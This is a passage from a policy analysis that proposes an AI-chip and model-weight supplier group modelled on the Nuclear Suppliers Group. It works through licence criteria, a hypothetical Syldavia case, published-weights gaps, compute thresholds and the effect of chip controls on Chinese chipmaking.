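| Dual-use list | AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, with limits on quantity | American chip licences |
| Recipient criteria | A law on frontier AI, secure data centres, and controls on resale and rental | Conditions on American chip sales to China |
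| Safeguards | Chip register, data-centre audits and hardware checks | No international inspectorate |
| Rule on copied plants | The same conditions for any model built from transferred weights | None |
| Black-box transfer | Hosted access, or a data centre that the supplier runs | Ordinary commercial hosting |
| Denial notification | Confidential notice naming the customer and its parent company | No published system for AI |
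| No-undercut commitment | Consultation before selling or renting to a refused customer | None |
| Consensus rule | Unanimity to change the rules, with licences left to each state | Private talks among allies |

Denial notices and the no-undercut commitment would need the least change. Both would have to cover rental, because a company that cannot buy chips from one member could otherwise rent them from another. The notices should also name the buyer's parent company, since a refused buyer can apply again through a subsidiary. The list should cover company takeovers, because a single sale can transfer all of a developer's weights and know-how.

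The security criterion would be hard for the suppliers themselves to meet. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.

### Two requests from one country

Suppose Syldavia, a country with no chip industry, makes two requests of an American company. Its health ministry wants hosted access to a frontier model for 40 hospitals. A state-owned company wants a copy of the model's weights and a cluster of 20,000 chips as powerful as the H100, so it can run the model itself and train better ones.

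The ministry's request would need no licence under these rules, because nothing on the list would leave the supplier's control. The company would check who the customer was, agree on a usage limit and watch for abuse. China's draft treats hosted access the same way.

Syldavia would bear the main risk, which is losing access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable its two most advanced models for all users, after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals (AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A hospital that relied on either model would have needed a replacement for more than two weeks. A supplier group that wanted countries to accept hosting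 should promise notice before any cut-off. It should also arrange a second host as a backup, as the IAEA's fuel bank is meant to be for reactor fuel.

The second request would need a licence for both parts. The cluster would be 26 times the size of the November threshold and, at the speed assumed earlier, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. Officials would ask whether Syldavia regulated frontier training, how well it guarded the site and who else would use the chips. If a denial notification showed that another member had refused chips to the cluster's largest planned tenant, the American government would have to consult that member before approving the sale.

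It might then allow a smaller cluster without that tenant, with every chip registered and regular audits, or a data centre that the American company ran itself. It should refuse the weights even if Syldavia met every criterion, because inspectors can return to a plant after a sale but nobody can recall a copied file. As under the 2011 nuclear rules, meeting the criteria would make a buyer eligible for a sale but not entitled to one. Syldavia could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so refusing the weights would leave it only about three months behind the best public models, while refusing the cluster would limit its training for much longer.

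### Rivals as fellow members

The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out cooperation. But the two superpowers mostly wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and neither needed the other's enrichment plants. China, by contrast, wants the chips that the United States withholds, and it would hardly join a group whose main purpose was to deny it those chips.

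Supporters can answer that the group doesn't need China at first, because the United States and its partners control the chip supply chain. But even those partners may be hard to unite. Morrison Foerster notes that allies as well as companies protested the diffusion rule. An allied group would also have no control over Chinese models, which include the best models available for anyone to download.

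The United States and China could still agree to withhold a few things from all other countries. They set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, and both worry about AI-driven cyberattacks. China would give up little by agreeing not to export AI designed to write malicious code, since it already proposes to ban such exports. To reach an agreement on chips, the two countries would have to settle their own dispute over them.

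### Published weights and the missing danger line

Published weights are the largest gap in any control on models. The diffusion rule exempted them, and so does China's draft. According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds that size but is not exempt because it is closed. A company may therefore need a licence to give one foreign customer a model that it could legally have released to the whole world. Nuclear suppliers also exempt public information, but someone who reads a published paper on centrifuges must still build them to enrich uranium, while published weights are already a usable model.

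Belfield proposes that regulators test high-risk models before release and have the power to require changes before authorising publication. This could work if every country with a leading developer did it, but a single exception would be enough to put a comparable model online. China might have its own reasons to restrict access to its models. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced ones.

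Governments also have no agreed measure of when a model becomes dangerous. Belfield defends compute thresholds because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, but the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. One of the other tests in China's draft is whether a model ranks in the top ten, but a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming any safer. Another requires a licence for an AI agent that can choose correctly among 200 outside tools at least 90% of the time, but this measures usefulness as much as danger.

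Supporters can reply that the nuclear limit of 20% uranium-235 is also a convention, and that suppliers have still found it useful. Even a rough limit lets companies know when to ask for a licence. But unlike 20% enrichment, which always means the same thing, a compute limit needs frequent revision, preferably with tests for particular dangers such as help with biological weapons.

### Slow rules and no inspectors

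Nuclear suppliers took seven years to agree on the 2011 rules, while at the recent rate the cost of a given AI ability would fall about 13-fold in one year. The need for unanimity is only part of the reason for delay, since the United States, acting alone, took 18 months to repeal a rule it had already stopped enforcing.

A supplier group could keep unanimity for its basic principles and let technical staff adjust thresholds by an agreed formula. Aarne and Petrie also discuss supermajority votes and rules that expire unless members renew them. Expiry would stop a single member from keeping an outdated rule indefinitely, but it would also let any one member end a useful rule by refusing to renew it. Supermajority votes would avoid both problems, if governments would accept being outvoted on national security.

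The lack of an inspectorate is harder to fix. The IAEA was 17 years old when the nuclear suppliers began to organise, and it had methods for measuring uranium and plutonium. An AI agency would need access to data centres that hold commercial secrets. Belfield proposes starting with the government institutes that already test AI models and gradually adding audits and inspections, though he expects his proposals to take years or decades. Registering chips could begin much sooner, and would let suppliers notice when a large batch went missing.

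### Do chip controls build Chinese chips?

China wanted to make its own chips long before the American controls of 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for greater self-sufficiency. Critics of the controls argue that refusing to sell chips pushes China to make its own. The controls probably did make the effort more urgent and give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The national fund raised its largest round, 344 billion yuan, in 2024. Refusals to supply Brazil's enrichment programme similarly changed its methods more than its aims.

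The evidence on what the controls have achieved is mixed. Reuters credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese rivals find ways around them. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese chipmaking would have grown if companies had been free to import.

Supporters reply that controls on chipmaking machines also slow the development of substitutes, so combining the two controls works better than refusing chips alone. This is their best answer, but it depends on continued cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. The January 2026 rule instead allows some chip sales to China, which may keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The cap limits China to a third of the combined supply of a given chip going to the United States and China. Those chips would also help Chinese developers train better models, and Beijing could still tell companies to buy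 domestic chips.

The greater danger for a supplier group is that China will start exporting advanced chips in large numbers. Syldavia could then buy its 20,000 chips from China, without a register or audits. The allies would need China's agreement for their rules to work, just as the first nuclear suppliers needed France's.
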